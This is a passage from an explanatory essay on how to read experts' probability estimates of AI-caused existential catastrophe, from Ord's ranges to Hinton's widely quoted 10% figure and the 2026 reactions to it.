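When gut feeling and stated probability support different decisions, a smaller step may satisfy both. A government could delay one dangerous kind of AI system for a year while it gathers evidence. Hinton's remark to the Guardian that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over is a reason to accept some losses from such a delay, since extinction, unlike a delay, can't be reversed. But a delay can also do permanent harm. If it postpones a cure for a disease by a year, patients will die who could have been saved.

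### Reporting a rough judgement

People who publish a figure often try to show how rough it is. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who wrote about collider safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He says his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and that each could easily be three times higher or lower.

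| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | Three times lower to three times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 3% to 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1% to 10% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |

On those terms, his figures support ranking AI above nuclear war, because the lowest figure for AI is about ten times the highest for nuclear war. They give weaker support for ranking AI above engineered pandemics, because those ranges overlap. One reader found even a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject, and suspected that after a decade of study a person might still be unsure of the order of magnitude.

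Other people give a range from the start. In a 2015 report included in Aird's database, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the century's risk from AI at 0% to 10%, but gave a single figure of 0.00013% for a major asteroid impact. Readers can tell from the form of each estimate which risk they thought they understood. A range like theirs can be left as the final answer, as supporters of imprecise probability recommend.

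A conditional estimate separates disagreement about how likely superintelligence is from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. In a 2014 interview, Armstrong put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at 50% if the AI was "actually superintelligent", and at 40% for AI in general. If weaker AI is harmless, these figures imply an 80% chance of superintelligence. Someone who accepts his 50% but thinks superintelligence is only 10% likely would then arrive at 5% overall. Armstrong also said that his number "fluctuates a lot".

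In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% in 2020, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure, largely to show how much he disagreed with Ord. Aird records these explanations in a column of notes. Someone who reads only the percentages will see about 10% for both Ord and Christiano, although Ord was estimating the chance of a catastrophe and Christiano a loss of expected value.

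Declining to give a number avoids that mistake, but the answer can still be quoted out of context. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". Articles soon quoted those two words, often without the joke or the question, which is why someone posted the longer exchange as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023).

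### September 2026

Such figures reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, writing that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios. Hubinger gave his figure of over 10% while publicly backing Coxon. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was not unreasonable. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, checked that she had heard him correctly, and when he said yes, she replied, "Wow… oh my God", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

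Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. They have good reason to, because if Boeing's head of safety gave a 10% chance of disaster, passengers would assume that engineers had based the figure on tests and accident records. But listeners who interpret Hinton's 10% the same way will miss several things they need to know.

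One difference is that Hinton's usual 10% to 20% covers the coming decades, while Derbyshire asked about a single decade. A steady risk of 10% per decade comes to 27% over thirty years, which is above his usual range. Anyone who treats both figures as measurements has to conclude that the risk will fall or that Hinton has contradicted himself. The figures don't conflict if he means by both only that the danger is serious.

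Estimates may also refer to different outcomes. Reports set extinction estimates beside the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. The number of independent sources is also easy to misjudge. Hinton's figure includes the opinions of people he knows, so a viewer who hears similar figures from him and other researchers may be hearing some of the same opinions twice.

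The listener also misses the hopeful part of the message. In the Austrian press, Hinton placed himself between deniers who put the chance of extinction at zero and doomers who put it at 99%. news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports him explaining that the figure also means people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. Derbyshire's reaction is understandable, but a 10% chance of death if nobody acts calls for a different response from a 10% chance that remains after everyone has done their best.

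Reading the figure as a measurement also makes it easy to attack. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he added. Huang is right that nobody obtained the 10% by experiment, but he has no experiment to support his own insistence that there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030. Hinton made this point to CNN, and suggested that Nvidia had a commercial interest in fast development. That interest is a reason to examine Huang's claim closely, but doesn't make his claim false.

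Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. But his bus example works only if listeners believe that the risk from AI is above the level at which they would change their plans, since people do board buses that have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. If a precaution requires little sacrifice, that level may be so low that it hardly matters whether he should have said 10% or 1%.

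*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a November interview in which Channel 4 News asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate humanity. He replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that." His wording doesn't suggest a measurement, but it fits both of his figures from 2024, and a government considering the $160 trillion policy would reject it at 15% and adopt it at 50%.
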